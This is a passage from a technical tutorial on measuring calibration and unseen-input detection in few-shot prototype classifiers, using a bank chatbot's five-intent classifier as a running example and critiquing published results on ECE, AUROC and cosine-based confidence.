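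$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The bank's chatbot has five fixed intents, so its builder would keep the classes the same and redraw only the support examples. With just five requests per intent, she can hold out one request at a time and build that intent's prototype from the other four.

She should not test a request against a prototype that includes it. If $z$ is the request's embedding and $c'$ is the mean embedding of the other four requests, the full prototype is $c = (z + 4c')/5$, so $z - c = \tfrac{4}{5}(z - c')$. The request's squared distance to $c$ is therefore 64% of its squared distance to $c'$, which makes the classifier look more accurate and more confident than it is.

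### One hundred queries

Suppose the builder collects 100 held-out requests and their confidences fall into three of the ten bins:

| Bin | Queries | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.156 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.20. In the diagram, the leftmost point almost touches the diagonal, the middle one lies clearly below it, and the rightmost one lies far below. Accuracy rises much too slowly with confidence, gaining only 0.17 from the lowest bin to the highest while confidence gains 0.41. The diagram doesn't show that the rightmost point represents 60 of the 100 queries, so many researchers print a histogram of the confidences with it.

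A calibrated classifier would get 15 or fewer of the 25 queries in the middle bin right about 7% of the time, so that gap could be chance and is only weak evidence of miscalibration. The top bin gives stronger evidence, because a calibrated classifier would get about 58 of those 60 queries right, give or take two, and this one got 42.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) recommends a general check of this kind, called consistency resampling. The tester resamples the recorded confidences and simulates an outcome for each, with the probability of "right" equal to the confidence, so the simulated classifier is calibrated by construction. Repeating this many times shows how large the gaps and the ECE become by chance alone. With the confidences in this example, a calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.045. The observed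 0.20 is far above that, but a difference of 0.02 between two classifiers would mean little with only 100 queries.

### What ECE misses

ECE averages over bins, so a large error in a rarely used bin barely affects it. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, 0.26 in the example. *Accelerating Convergence in Bayesian Few-Shot Classification* (2024) reports an ECE of 0.010 but an MCE of 0.243 for a prototypical network trained on one set of handwritten characters (Omniglot) and tested on another (EMNIST). With an ECE of 0.010, a bin with a gap of 0.243 can hold at most about 4% of the queries. Those queries matter if the chatbot acts only on confidences in that bin. In small tests, though, the MCE often comes from the bin with the fewest queries and the most noise.

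ECE also ignores whether a classifier is useful. One that gives each of five equally common classes a probability of 0.2 is right 20% of the time and has an ECE of 0. The Brier score and the log loss expose it, because they judge the whole probability vector against the true label:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\log p_{\text{true}}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both scores are averages over queries, and lower is better. The uninformative classifier gets a Brier score of 0.80 and a log loss of 1.61.

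If the four losing classes share the remaining probability equally, the 60 queries in the top bin, with a confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.70, have a Brier score of 0.57 and a log loss of 1.41. The same answers with a confidence of 0.70 would have scored 0.49 and 1.03. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily because it grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, while the Brier score never exceeds 2.

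Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Bauer, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Discriminative k-shot learning using probabilistic models*, fitted logistic regression to the embeddings of a few examples per class and tested it on 600 random tasks from miniImageNet. Changing the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the fitted weights small, had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on calibration, and no setting was best for both.

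The Brier score and the log loss mix calibration with accuracy. *Transductive Decoupled Variational Inference for Few-Shot Classification* (2022) reports both ECE and the Brier score for networks trained on miniImageNet and tested on photographs of birds. The prototypical network had an ECE of 0.009 and a Brier score of 0.604. A method based on Gaussian processes had a worse ECE, 0.020, but a better Brier score, 0.556, most likely because it was more accurate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues found that the versions of a small digit-recognition network with the best log loss regularly failed their calibration test. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore mislead readers.

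### Choices that change the number

The number of bins matters most when there are few queries. If all 100 queries go into one bin, the ECE is the difference between the overall confidence of 0.846 and the overall accuracy of 0.65, which is again 0.20. The result is the same only because the classifier in this example is overconfident in every bin. If it were underconfident in one bin and overconfident in another, merging the bins would cancel part of the error. If each bin holds a single query, the ECE rises to about 0.38, because each bin's accuracy is then either 0 or 1, and any confidence between those values differs from it. Splitting bins can raise the ECE but never lower it. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of queries, which at least avoids nearly empty bins.

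For few-shot classifiers, the tester must also choose whether to compute one ECE over the pooled queries of all episodes or compute an ECE for each episode and average them. If a calibrated classifier's 75 queries per episode spread evenly over five bins, with confidences from 0.3 to 0.9, its average ECE per episode would be about 0.09, entirely from sampling noise. Pooling 3,000 such episodes would reduce the ECE to below 0.002.

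Pooling has the opposite fault of hiding real errors. Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.7 on every query, but is right 90% of the time on easy episodes and 50% on hard ones. If the two are equally common, the pooled ECE is 0, although the confidence is off by 0.2 in every episode. The bank has one set of intents, which may be easy or hard, so a pooled benchmark result is weak evidence about its chatbot. A better test is to pool many queries for the builder's own five intents.

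A large number of episodes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019) reports calibration over 15,504 tasks from miniImageNet, which is the number of ways to choose five classes from the dataset's 20 test classes. The result may be very precise for those 20 classes but a poor guide to other classes.

The largest of N softmax probabilities is never below 1/N. If confidence is divided into ten equal-width bins, the two bins below 0.2 are therefore always empty in 5-way episodes, and the five below 0.5 are always empty in 2-way episodes. This difference in usable bins makes an ECE from 2-way episodes hard to compare with one from 20-way episodes.

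Finally, the number that goes into the calculation has to be a probability. A raw cosine fits the same formula and produces a figure that looks like an ECE, but adding 0.1 to every cosine would change that figure without changing a single answer. Applying a softmax to cosines without rescaling them causes a different problem. With five classes and a temperature of 1, the highest possible confidence is

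$$\frac{e}{e + 4e^{-1}} \approx 0.65$$

and that requires a cosine of 1 with one prototype and −1 with the rest. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would then have an ECE of at least 0.30, all of it from underconfidence. Since ECE discards the sign of each gap, only the diagram would reveal the direction.

### Published results for few-shot classifiers

Prototypical networks have done rather well in such tests. *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (Snell and Zemel, 2020) compared them with other few-shot methods on 3,000 random 5-way 5-shot episodes per setting, using the same small four-layer image network for nearly all methods. The paper's own method puts a Gaussian process on top of the encoder and averages over many scoring functions that fit the support set, whereas a prototype classifier uses a single mean per class. Pólya-Gamma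 variables are auxiliary random numbers that make this averaging tractable.

They judged their method the best calibrated overall, but the prototypical network came close or did better in some settings. The table combines their accuracies with the calibration errors listed in *Accelerating Convergence in Bayesian Few-Shot Classification*.

| Training and test images | Accuracy of the prototypical network | ECE | MCE |
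|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, then other bird species | 75.9% | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| miniImageNet, then birds | 52.2% | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Omniglot, then EMNIST characters | 87.2% | 0.010 | 0.243 |

The lowest ECE occurs where accuracy is also lowest. In that setting, *Transductive Decoupled Variational Inference for Few-Shot Classification* reports an ECE of 0.275 for a method that trains a new final layer on the support set, and 0.234 for one that learns its own similarity function. A likely reason for the difference is the training loss. A prototypical network minimises log loss on queries outside the support set, which is close to what the calibration test measures. A new layer fitted to 25 examples can produce near-certain predictions on those examples and similarly confident predictions on all other inputs.

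Snell and Zemel also tested corrupted inputs by adding heavy noise to both support examples and queries. For the network trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 32.3%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.604 to 0.779, close to the 0.80 that results from giving every class equal probability. A Bayesian method that adapts the last layer of its network to each task did no better than chance on noisy birds, with an accuracy of 20.2%, and its Brier score of 1.133 shows that it was confident in its wrong predictions. The experiment did not cover clean support examples with noisy queries, which is the usual case in a deployed chatbot, where only the queries contain typos.

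Linghu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, report larger errors for Meta-Baseline, a classifier that compares queries with class means by cosine. Their remedy turns each score into an amount of evidence for a class, adds evidence from a frozen copy of the pretrained network, and computes the probabilities from the totals. These are the ECEs for the four-layer encoder, where tieredImageNet is a larger relative of miniImageNet:

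| Dataset and shots | Meta-Baseline | With evidential learning |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 0.147 | 0.036 |
| tieredImageNet, 1-shot | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| tieredImageNet, 5-shot | 0.253 | 0.162 |

The gains here are large but not universal. Evidential learning raised the ECE of DeepEMD, which matches image patches, from 0.040 to 0.054 on 5-shot tasks from the FC100 dataset.

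Meta-Baseline's calibration errors may well come from underconfidence. On tieredImageNet, going from one example per class to five raised the accuracy by 17.4 percentage points and the ECE by 17.2. This would happen if the accuracy rose while the confidence stayed at about 0.43. If so, a tester who read the ECE of 0.253 as overconfidence and lowered the confidences would make the calibration worse.

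Linghu and colleagues write that they averaged the ECE over test episodes, but the 0.0011 in the table is far too small for that. In an episode of 75 queries, chance alone moves the accuracy by several percentage points. The low values make sense only if they pooled the queries or used very large episodes.

Mattos and Silva (2026) compared calibration methods in *MOCHI*, a paper on graph neural networks. Many of these networks score a query by its inner product with each prototype, which is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Mattos and Silva generated 500 artificial embeddings in five classes and computed the ECE with 15 bins, averaging over 20 runs. When they moved all the embeddings away from the origin by the same vector $t$, the prototype classifier had an ECE of 0.44. Temperature scaling, which fits the softmax temperature to the support set, reduced it to 0.22, and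 logistic regression had an ECE of 0.001.

The shift adds $t \cdot c_k$ to the score of class $k$, and because this amount differs between classes, no single temperature can remove it. In another test, with classes at different distances from the origin, the three ECEs were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.001. The shift does not affect squared Euclidean distance, so the 0.44 is evidence against raw inner products more than against prototypes. The task was probably also easy, since an ECE of 0.001 on at most 500 queries is hardly possible unless nearly every prediction is correct and has confidence near 1.

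### The case against ECE

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, object that a tiny change in the confidences can change the ECE greatly. In their example, a classifier gets one of two equally common inputs wrong and the other right, and reports 0.5 for both. It is right half the time at confidence 0.5, so its ECE is 0. If it instead reports 0.49 for the input it gets wrong and 0.51 for the other, its accuracy is 0 at the first confidence and 1 at the second, and the ECE rises to 0.49.

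Binning instead makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice, the number of bins. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two inputs and gives 0.49. Eleven bins put both inputs in the middle bin and give 0. The problem also arises with real networks. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

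They propose to measure the distance to calibration, meaning the smallest average change to the confidences that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. In the example it is 0.01, since moving both confidences back to 0.5 is enough. This distance is hard to compute and depends on the inputs themselves, so they look for measures that use only confidences and outcomes and still track it. One that qualifies is the Laplace kernel calibration error, which has no bins. Write $c_i$ for the confidence on query $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. Then

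$$\text{kCE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(r_i - c_i)(r_j - c_j)\,e^{-|c_i - c_j|}}$$

kCE gives more weight to pairs of queries with similar confidences, so errors in opposite directions at nearly the same confidence cancel. For the two inputs, kCE is about 0.05 instead of 0.49. For the 100 bank requests, it is about 0.19, assuming each request has the mean confidence of its bin. The two measures agree on the bank requests because the classifier is overconfident almost everywhere.

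Błasiok and colleagues also endorse smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with smoothly varying weights, and interval calibration error, which randomises the width and position of the bins. Testers can keep ordinary bins if they shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result. This gives a loose upper bound on the true distance. With bins of width 0.1, the bank's 0.20 becomes about 0.30, and even a perfect classifier could not score below 0.1.

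No single replacement has become standard. *h-calibration* (2025) proposes a method for correcting confidences and compares it with 20 earlier methods on 15 tasks, using ten measures of top-class calibration. The new method had the best average on all ten, but the runner-up varied by measure. When two classifiers are that close, their order under any one measure is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

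### Why a good result leaves unseen inputs open

All these measures use only queries whose true class is in the support set. Suppose the bank's classifier has an ECE of 0 on such queries. If its encoder changed only for requests that match none of the five intents, and now placed them all exactly on the transfer prototype, the ECE would still be 0. The MCE, Brier score and log loss would also stay the same, because the calculations don't include those requests. The results would be the same if the encoder placed those requests far from every prototype.

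Snell and Zemel therefore ran a separate test for unseen inputs. Each episode had 75 queries from its five classes and 75 from five other classes, and they ranked the queries by their largest score before the softmax.

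## Testing the classifier on inputs from outside its classes

Snell and Zemel computed an AUROC for each of 1,000 episodes and averaged the results. This average measures how well a classifier ranks known-class queries above unseen inputs. The bank's builder also has to pick a threshold and count the mistakes it causes, which requires carefully chosen test inputs and several more measures.

### Close and remote unseen inputs

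*Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a test task as a support set with two sets of queries, one to classify and one to reject. Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on 1,000 such tasks per dataset in *One Representation to Rule Them All*. Each task was a 5-way 5-shot episode with eight queries per class and 40 unseen inputs from other classes of the same dataset.

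Unseen inputs from the same dataset make the test hard. If the support set consists of Newfoundlands and pugs, a photograph of a Labrador belongs to neither class but is still a picture of a dog. Kvinge and colleagues contrast this with common tests of out-of-distribution detection, in which researchers mix noise or handwritten digits into a set of colour photographs.

The bank's builder needs to test both close and remote unseen inputs. Close ones ask for banking services that the chatbot lacks, such as "raise my credit limit". Remote ones are about sports or consist of random keystrokes. Remote inputs are not always easier to detect, since Hein and colleagues' network was more confident on smoothed noise than on photographs from unfamiliar classes. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covers a similar range with images. One of its tests treats ten ImageNet classes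 as known and 20 others, including similar ones, as unseen, and then swaps the two sets. Another treats all of ImageNet as known and uses three other image collections as unseen inputs.

She should report the AUROCs for close and remote requests separately, because the AUROC on a mixture of unseen inputs is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. If a classifier gets 0.65 on close requests and 0.99 on remote ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 0.82, and one with nine remote requests for every close one gives 0.96.

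A published AUROC is also a poor guide to other kinds of data. Kvinge and colleagues used the distance to the nearest prototype as one of their scores. Their encoders started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in episodes, either on other classes of the test dataset or on ImageNet. These are the AUROCs:

| Test images | Episodes from the same dataset | Episodes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
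| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.886 | 0.801 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| Fruit | – | 0.953 |
| Textures | – | 0.727 |
| Aircraft | – | 0.594 |

The first two rows show how much worse the results are when the encoder was trained on different data. The result for aircraft is close to guessing, but types of aircraft also look alike. Without an encoder trained on aircraft for comparison, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the encoder's unfamiliarity with them. The ImageNet encoder reached 0.950 on held-back ImageNet classes. That figure is probably too high, because the pretrained weights normally come from training on all of ImageNet's classes, including the ones held back here.

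### Setting the threshold on separate data

*Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), a paper on identifying people by their veins, divides the work into three phases. The first averages seven images of each known person into a prototype. The second chooses a threshold on a validation set containing known people and "pseudo-unknowns", who are treated as unknown. The third applies this threshold to new images of known and unknown people. The threshold is supposed to maximise either a classification rate or the AUROC, but the AUROC can't be used to choose a threshold because it has the same value at every threshold.

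For the bank, the builder can split the known-class requests at random, but she should split the unseen requests by topic. If questions about mortgages appear in both halves, the test measures only how well the threshold works on topics she anticipated. If she also trains the encoder with stand-in unknowns, which are training examples that represent unseen inputs, their topics should not appear in either half.

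Some networks train on "negatives", images from classes that the network should reject. Testing only on those classes can overstate how much the training helps on unseen classes, which are absent from training. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports results for both, with softmax confidence as the score. One training method raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.918 on the negative classes, but only from 0.773 to 0.818 on the unseen classes. Another method, which puts all negatives into one extra "garbage" class, raised the AUROC to 0.865 on the negative classes but lowered it to 0.762 on the unseen classes.

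### Forty requests and a threshold

Suppose the builder tests the chatbot on 20 requests from known classes and 20 from unseen classes, and records each request's cosine similarity to the nearest prototype, rounded to one decimal place. The chatbot accepts every request whose similarity is at or above the threshold.

| Cosine | Known-class requests | Unseen requests | False rejection rate with threshold here | False acceptance rate with threshold here |
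|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the chatbot rejects four of the 20 known-class requests and accepts four of the 20 unseen ones. The two error rates are equal, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. The EER is convenient for comparing classifiers, but the threshold that produces it is rarely the right one to use, because one kind of mistake is usually more harmful than the other. A bank would probably rather ask a customer to rephrase a transfer request than send money by mistake.

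A common alternative is to fix the share of known-class queries that must be accepted, usually at 95%, and report the false acceptance rate at that threshold, often called FPR95. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 known-class requests and half of the unseen ones. This measure is unstable in small tests. If one more known-class request had a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the threshold would have to drop to 0.5, and the false acceptance rate would rise from 50% to 80%.

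The AUROC compares every known-class request with every unseen one, which makes 400 pairs. The known-class request has the higher cosine in 325 pairs and ties in 43. Counting ties as half gives 346.5 out of 400, or 0.87. The AUROC is this high even though the chatbot accepts half of all unseen requests at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class requests, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that the builder would never use.

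*Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an equivalent calculation for distance-based classifiers. The tester measures each input's distance to its nearest prototype and tries a series of thresholds on that distance. For each threshold, the tester plots the share of unseen inputs correctly flagged against the share of known-class queries wrongly flagged. The area under the curve is the AUROC.

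The number of mistakes depends on how common unseen inputs are, even though neither error rate does. At a threshold of 0.7, 20% of the accepted requests in the example are unseen. With the same error rates, that share would be 2.7% if one request in ten were unseen and 69% if nine in ten were. *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2023) describes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) as more informative than AUROC when the data are highly unbalanced. AUPR depends on the share of unseen inputs, so two AUPRs are comparable only if that share was the same in both tests.

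None of these measures depends on whether an accepted request gets the right intent. *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition* (2021) therefore adds the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At each threshold, the tester calculates the share of all known-class queries that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly. The tester then plots this share against the false acceptance rate, and the OSCR is the area under the curve. If 14 of the 16 known-class requests accepted at 0.7 get the right intent, the point for that threshold is at 70% correct (14 of all 20 known-class requests) and 20% false acceptance. A classifier that ranks every known-class query above every unseen input, but picks the right class for only 80% of known-class queries, has an AUROC of 1 and an OSCR of 0.8.

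### One threshold for many tasks

Averaging the AUROC over episodes, as Snell and Zemel did, can hide that different episodes need different thresholds. Suppose the known-class queries in one episode all have a cosine of 0.9 and the unseen inputs 0.7, while in a second episode the values are 0.7 and 0.5. The AUROC is 1 in each episode, so the average is also 1. But a threshold of 0.8 rejects every known-class query in the second episode, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts every unseen input in the first. Pooling the queries before computing the AUROC gives 0.875, which reveals some of the problem.

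Huang and colleagues give an example of two tasks with the same unseen queries, where a threshold that works for one task can fail for the other. This problem hardly matters to a builder with five fixed intents, who can set a threshold for those alone. But a company that supplies chatbots to hundreds of banks, all with the same threshold, should pool the scores from all the banks when it tests the classifier.

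### ECE when every query is unseen

Calibration error is harder to apply to unseen inputs. Some researchers compute the ECE on episodes in which every query is an unseen input, and the result depends on how they mark the answers. If every answer counts as wrong, the accuracy is zero in every bin, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. Softmax confidence over $N$ classes is never below $1/N$, so this ECE can't fall below 0.5 with two classes, 0.2 with five or 0.05 with 20. Even a five-class classifier that gives all classes equal probability on every unseen input, which is the best a softmax allows, has an ECE of 0.2.

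Test code often expects a label for every query, and a researcher may satisfy it by giving each unseen input one of the $N$ labels at random. About one answer in $N$ then counts as right by luck, whatever the confidence. With enough queries,

$$\text{ECE} \approx \text{mean confidence} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Under the second rule, the classifier with equal probabilities gets an ECE of about 0 instead of 0.2. With a mean confidence of 0.7 and five classes, the ECE is 0.7 under the first rule and about 0.5 under the second. Willette and colleagues report ECEs as low as 0.172 for 5-way episodes of this kind. This is below 0.2, so their test must have counted some answers as right.

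Under either rule, the ECE on unseen inputs depends only on the classifier's mean confidence on them, so a classifier that is unsure about everything, for instance because of a high temperature, can have a low ECE. Willette and colleagues similarly attribute one of their baselines' good result on unseen classes to underconfidence on known ones.

Mixing known-class and unseen queries doesn't remove the difficulty, because the ECE then depends on the share of queries that are unseen. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on known-class queries in every bin, a share $u$ of the queries is unseen, and all answers to unseen inputs count as wrong. The ECE of the mixture is then $u$ times the mean confidence on the unseen inputs. If that mean is 0.6, the ECE is 0.30 when half the queries are unseen and 0.06 when a tenth are.

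### The ProtoInfoMax measurements

Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoInfoMax*, tested text classifiers for overconfidence on both known-class queries and unseen inputs. They compared a plain prototypical network with O-Proto, the earlier method of Tan and colleagues, and with two networks of their own, ProtoInfoMax and ProtoInfoMax++. The new networks are trained to give inputs that stand in for unseen ones a low similarity to the prototypes, and ProtoInfoMax++ also compares keywords.

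Ni'mah and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for product-review queries from the known classes, "positive" and "negative", with 100 support examples per class. They used each query's cosine similarity to the winning prototype as the confidence. The plain network gave every query a cosine of at least 0.9. The two new networks had the lowest expected calibration errors, 18.66 for ProtoInfoMax and 16.40 for ProtoInfoMax++ on a scale from 0 to 100. Ni'mah and colleagues conclude that the new networks are less prone to overconfidence, but note that all four models tend towards it.

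The improvement may be modest. The plain network classified about 71.5% of the known-class queries correctly. If all its confidences lie between 0.9 and 1, its ECE should be roughly 0.19 to 0.29. On that estimate, ProtoInfoMax++ reduced the ECE by 0.02 to 0.12, and ProtoInfoMax reduced it by at most 0.10 and possibly by almost nothing. The new networks were also less accurate on these queries, at 68.5% for ProtoInfoMax++ and 63.5% for ProtoInfoMax.

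The test was also small, with 50 known-class queries in each of four review categories. With 200 queries, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, which is more than the difference of 0.023 between the two new networks. Ni'mah and colleagues also chose the training epoch for each diagram by its accuracy on the test queries, so the diagrams don't come from a fully independent test.

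### Cosine in place of confidence

A more basic problem is that a cosine is not a probability. Ni'mah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they "abuse terminology" by calling it a confidence score, and cite Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019), *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, as a precedent. But Xing and colleagues found that how close an input was to its predicted class was a poor guide to accuracy. They sorted test images by Euclidean distance to a class centre and plotted the accuracy in each group. Accuracy fell steadily to almost zero as the distance to the true class's centre grew, partly because an image far from its own centre is more likely to be nearer to another. The curve was less steady when they used the distance to the predicted class's centre. Since the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, they trained a separate model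 to estimate confidence. Their results offer no support for using the raw score, though they tested ordinary image classifiers with Euclidean distance, so the results don't settle how cosine behaves in few-shot text classification.

Using the cosine as confidence also distorts the diagrams. ProtoInfoMax and O-Proto appear underconfident at cosines between 0 and 0.2, where their accuracy was high. At least part of this apparent underconfidence arises because the diagrams plot a cosine of 0.1 as a 10% chance of being right, in a task where random guessing is right half the time.

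The plain network's apparent overconfidence is open to a similar doubt. Suppose a query has a cosine of 1 with the winning prototype and 0.9 with the other, which is plausible if the encoder crowds its embeddings into a narrow cone. A softmax with a temperature of 1 gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.52$$

A network that is right 71.5% of the time would be underconfident by about 0.19 if its confidences were like this one, and overconfident by 0.285 if it used the cosine as its confidence. The diagram is good evidence against reading the plain network's cosines as probabilities, but it doesn't show how well the network's softmax confidence is calibrated.

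### Thresholds and histograms for unseen inputs

For unseen inputs, Ni'mah and colleagues first looked at the thresholds in a different task, recognising chatbot intents. They set each threshold at the cosine where false acceptance and false rejection on the test predictions were closest to equal. O-Proto's threshold was 0.97 at the start of training and 0.93 at epoch 40, compared with 0.87 for ProtoInfoMax and 0.74 for ProtoInfoMax++ at epoch 40. The researchers interpreted O-Proto's high thresholds as a sign that it is overconfident.

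A high threshold doesn't show this by itself, since some encoders produce higher cosines than others. The threshold is more informative when combined with the error rate, because the false acceptance rate at this threshold is close to the EER. O-Proto's EER on the intent task with two known classes was 48%. If the rate at epoch 40 was similar, about half of the unseen requests had a cosine of 0.93 or more. A builder who reused a threshold of 0.74 from ProtoInfoMax++ with O-Proto would then accept at least that many unseen requests, and probably more.

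Testers normally compute an EER by choosing the threshold on the test predictions, which does little harm when the aim is to compare networks. But a builder can't use that EER to predict her error rates, because she has to fix the threshold before the requests arrive. To estimate those rates, Ni'mah and colleagues would have had to choose the threshold on their validation tasks and apply it unchanged to the test tasks.

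They also plotted histograms of the cosines for unseen reviews in the sentiment task. The mean was 0.66 for O-Proto, 0.58 for ProtoInfoMax and 0.67 for ProtoInfoMax++. They compared each mean with the network's accuracy, the share of unseen reviews that fell below the threshold. O-Proto's accuracy was 0.59, lower than its mean cosine, which they took as overconfidence. The two new networks had accuracies above their mean cosines, so they judged both better calibrated.

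This comparison does not test calibration, because the cosine measures how much a review resembles a known class, while the accuracy measures how often the network rejects unseen reviews. If a network gave every unseen review a cosine of 0.1 and correctly rejected them all, its accuracy would exceed its mean cosine by 0.9, and it would look severely underconfident. ProtoInfoMax++ gave unseen reviews a slightly higher mean cosine than O-Proto did, and it passed the comparison only because more of them fell below its own threshold.

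Testing calibration here would require each network to output a probability that a review is unseen. The tester would then group a mixture of known-class and unseen reviews by that probability and check what share of each group was unseen. The histograms contain only unseen reviews, so that share would be 100% whatever probability the network gave.

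## Choosing the distance, the normalisation and the temperature

In the tests by Ni'mah and colleagues, a threshold suited to one network would have accepted at least half of the unseen requests on another. The builder therefore needs to know how a score is computed before interpreting it. She chooses how to compare two vectors, whether to rescale them first, and what number to multiply the scores by before the softmax. Most published comparisons of these options measure only accuracy, but changing the scale can move the confidence for a single query from 0.25 to 0.99 without changing any of the answers.

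### Euclidean distance or cosine

Snell and colleagues trained the same small network with Euclidean distance and with cosine distance, and tested both versions on 5-way tasks from miniImageNet. With five examples per class and 20-class training episodes, accuracy was 68.2% with Euclidean distance and 51.5% with cosine. With one example per class, it was 49.2% and 43.6%. They suspected that cosine did worse because each class's examples are averaged. The mean of a set of points minimizes the total squared distance to them, and the same is true for the family of measures called Bregman divergences. Cosine distance is not in that family, so the Gaussian reading of the softmax no longer applies.

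Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, suspected the softmax instead. They repeated the experiment and added a third version, which multiplies the cosines by a constant tuned on validation classes. These are the accuracies on 5-way 5-shot tasks after training on 5-way episodes:

| Score | miniImageNet | FC100 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 67.7% | 51.1% |
| Cosine | 54.5% | 40.9% |
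| Cosine with a tuned scale | 68.2% | 51.0% |

Neither plain nor scaled cosine is a Bregman divergence, so the averaging step can't explain much of the gap. A more likely cause is that unscaled cosines limit how confident the network can be. In a training episode with 20 classes, the softmax confidence can't exceed 0.28, and the loss stays above 1.27 even for a perfectly placed query, so training keeps moving queries that are already in the right place. With squared distance, the encoder can set its own scale by producing longer embeddings.

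Results on sound recordings are mixed. Pons, Serrà and Serra (2018), in *Training Neural Audio Classifiers with Few Data*, compared cosine with Euclidean distance on ten classes of city sounds and 15 classes of acoustic scenes. Cosine was about 5% more accurate on the city sounds with 20 or more training examples per class, while Euclidean distance was much more accurate on the scenes with more than ten. They trained and tested on the same classes, so the results are weak evidence of how the two scores compare on new ones.

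None of these experiments tested confidence. If Pons and colleagues put cosine into the softmax without a scale, as in their formula, the confidence over ten classes could not exceed 0.45. The network's accuracy was above 60%, so it would have been badly underconfident even though it was the more accurate of the two. For unseen inputs, the only firm difference is still that confidence usually approaches 1 far from the prototypes with squared distance but levels off with cosine.

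### Removing the length

If the query $z$ and the prototype $c$ both have length 1, the choice of distance mostly disappears, because

$$-\lVert z-c\rVert^2 = 2\cos(z,c) - 2$$

For unit vectors, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The constant cancels in the softmax, so negative squared distance gives the same probabilities as cosine similarity with a scale of 2. The remaining choice is whether vector length should affect the prediction.

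The identity also weakens an argument in *HYCAL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which adds cosine to Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by how widely the embeddings spread along it. The paper argues that the two measures carry independent information when the spread is equal in all directions, but for unit vectors each can then be computed from the other. Any gain from combining them must therefore come from the measured spread. On a frozen CLIP encoder and eight image datasets, the method averaged 54.5% accuracy, against 53.5% for the best rival.

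Length matters most for classifiers that score by the dot product, $\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert\cos\theta$. A longer query multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature for that query. Mattos and Silva describe this effect in graph networks trained to predict links, where the length of a node's embedding grows roughly with the square root of its number of links. Suppose two nodes have 4 and 36 links, so their embeddings have lengths 2 and 6. Both embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 with one unit-length prototype and 0.6 with four others. The softmax confidence is 0.31 for the first node and 0.60 for the second, although their embeddings point in the same direction and they get the same label.

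Squared distance has the same weakness. When the prototypes are equally long, doubling the length of the query doubles the differences between its squared distances to them. Dividing each embedding by its length prevents this. It also tends to raise accuracy. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) attributes this gain to removing the variation in length, because normalising barely changes the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes.

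Normalising embeddings to unit length discards whatever the length encoded. Mattos and Silva object to it for graphs because length distinguishes hubs from peripheral nodes. The loss may be more serious for unseen inputs, since Pearce and colleagues argued that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter embeddings. A builder can still record each length before normalising and check on her own test requests whether it separates known inputs from unseen ones.

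### Where the origin lies

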